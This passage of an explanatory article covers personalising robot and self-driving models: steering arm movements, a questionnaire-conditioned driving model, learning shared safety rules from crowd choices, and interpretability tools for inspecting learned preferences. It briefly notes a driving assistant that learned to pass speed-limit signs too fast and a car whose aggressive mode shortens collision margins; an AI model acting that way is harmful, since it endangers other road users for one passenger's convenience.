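movement = ordinary + 5 × (preferred − ordinary)

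This can push the robot beyond anything it has done before, and the user then picks from the new attempts. On a real arm, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the height at which it carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, and it still completed the task more than 90% of the time in most rounds. In simulation, strong steering lowered task success by 20 to 30 percentage points in some tests. In another test, success fell to about 30%, apparently because the original model always moved in nearly the same way, leaving little variety to build on.

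An owner could in principle use this method to teach a robot about her cushions without explaining what was wrong with them, though she would have to watch perhaps 150 attempts. Rho and colleagues did not test that. In their simulated household tasks, they used a formula instead of a person to choose the favourites, for example by ranking attempts by the greatest height a bowl reached.

### A car that starts from a questionnaire

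For *Drive My Way*, thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. They then used a simulator to drive through 20 situations, such as overtaking and merging.

One network turned each driver's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers, and another did the same for recordings of their driving. The developers trained the two networks together to match each stretch of driving to the right person's answers. They then gave the numbers from the questionnaire to a vision-language-action model and rewarded it for driving as that person had. The model keeps its original plan and learns small corrections to speed and steering. A new driver only has to fill in the questionnaire, but two people who give the same answers get the same list of numbers, however differently they drive.

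For momentary instructions such as "I'm late for work", the developers used a different reward:

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

GPT-5 proposed the weights, a preferred speed, and limits on risk and rough handling for each instruction and situation, and experts reviewed its proposals. With fixed weights, the car averaged almost the same speed under cautious instructions (7.75 metres per second) as under aggressive ones (7.86). With adjusted weights, it averaged 6.18 under cautious instructions and 7.72 under aggressive ones.

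Trips succeeded 71.6% of the time with cautious instructions and 67.4% of the time with aggressive ones. Aggressive instructions also allowed a shorter time to collision, so a passenger who says she is late reduces the safety margin for everyone on the road. The same problem arose with the assistant that learned to pass speed-limit signs too fast.

To test the long-term style, the developers grouped drivers by their recordings and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. They trained on 25 people and reported detailed results for two of them and two other drivers. The car matched the right group on about 11 of 12 routes for each driver used in training and 10 of 12 for each of the others, compared with three to seven for an earlier method. Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with each person's own and rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10 on average.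 The car's driving resembled theirs well, but many people do not want a car that drives as they do, and nobody in this test reported whether they would like to ride in it.

Another five evaluators rated how well the car followed instructions, taking comfort, efficiency and safety into account. They gave the new model between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the model it was based on. In all four types of situation, two evaluators gave their highest scores to the cautious drives, two to the aggressive ones and one to the neutral ones. Their ratings of the original model show the same pattern, so their scores probably reflect their own taste in driving as well as how well the car followed instructions.

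### Safety requirements that choices reveal

Some preferences are so widely shared that nobody mentions them. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, asked whether a program could learn such requirements from the choices of people who want different things. They split each person's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

r = r_personal + r_shared

The shared part of the reward is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe behaviour to any unsafe one, whatever their goals. For example, if each step can add or subtract at most 1 point of personal reward, two behaviours can differ by at most 20 points over ten steps, so a penalty above 20 outweighs any difference in personal reward. Lin and Brown proved that, with unlimited data of this kind, a single reward function learned from everyone's choices will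 also rank safe behaviour above unsafe.

Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task works poorly. The learned reward also contains the crowd's personal goals, and the people who supply the most comparisons have the most influence on it. If most people in the data like a robot to move slowly, it will tend to move slowly even when the new task calls for speed. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to the learned reward.

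Lin and Brown instead had the program infer groups of users with similar goals and learn skills that suited each group. A higher-level controller then chose among these skills and was rewarded only for completing the new task. Because people in every group had avoided unsafe behaviour, the skills mostly did too. In six simulated environments, two versions of the method reduced safety violations to 2% and 3% of the level for programs optimised only for the task. They also obtained 92% and 93% of the task reward of a method given the true safety rule.

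The researchers simulated the crowd in these experiments. They wrote the safety rule, used it to generate the crowd's choices, and hid it from the learning program. The experiments therefore show that choices can reveal an unstated requirement if everybody holds it and it outweighs everything else. Real people often accept some risk to save time, as the drivers who accelerated past speed-limit signs did. If most of a crowd does so, the program could learn that mild speeding is acceptable. The program also needs comparisons that include unsafe behaviour. Lin and Brown trained unsafe robots to supply them, but a household's recordings may contain no example of a robot swinging a knife near a child. Safety also got worse when the researchers randomly reversed some of the choices.

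A requirement that only one household has, such as keeping nuts away from a child with an allergy, would not count as shared, so that household would do better to write it down.

### Inspecting and correcting what the model has learned

Rho and colleagues' method adjusts about 467 million numbers in the simulated version of the robot's model. If the robot begins to carry cups too high, its owner cannot find the cause by looking through those numbers. She may also be unable to tell whether the robot learned the habit from her choices or had it from the start.

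Further training might correct the habit but damage something else, as it did when Li and colleagues added preferences after ordinary training. In a test close to deleting a preference, they trained the model on two preferences together and on one of them alone, then asked it to follow only the other. It completed 37.5% of the tasks but never satisfied that other preference. With LoRA, an owner could at least remove all the added weights and restore the robot's original model, but she would lose every preference stored in them.

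Researchers have begun to look for preferences inside these models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal components associated with groups of related words, such as words for slowness. They held the activity of selected components at a fixed level while the model ran, without retraining it. On a real arm, strengthening the "low" components produced the lowest movements. Strengthening the "slow" components had a similar effect on the speed the model proposed, although the robot did not carry out those proposals. Both changes had more effect than adding the word to the instruction. Strengthening the "high" and "fast" components made little difference, perhaps because the model already represented its normal movements as high and fast.

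This gives an owner a possible but not yet reliable control for speed. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of components can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that its meaning can shift between models and tasks. Their method also starts from words, so it offers no obvious way to find a preference the owner can't put into words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts from events in recordings of the robot's behaviour and looks for internal features that accompany them. With a similar method, an owner might mark the moments that bother her. According to the paper, however, a robot's model may not contain cleanly separated features.

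Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping personal information outside the model. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a separate program that recognises a user's own objects and rewrites the instruction for the robot, so the robot's model needs no extra training. This should also make it easier to find and correct a mistake about which cup is the user's. The researchers leave finer preferences, such as where the robot should touch the cup, to future work, although these are the hardest to put in an instruction.

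An owner can also check a model by watching what it does, without understanding its weights. Before accepting an update, she could have the robot repeat a few familiar tasks in her kitchen, including some that the new preference should not affect. Measures like Li and colleagues' could automate these checks for preferences that someone has named, but she would have to check unnamed ones herself, such as her preference about the cushions.
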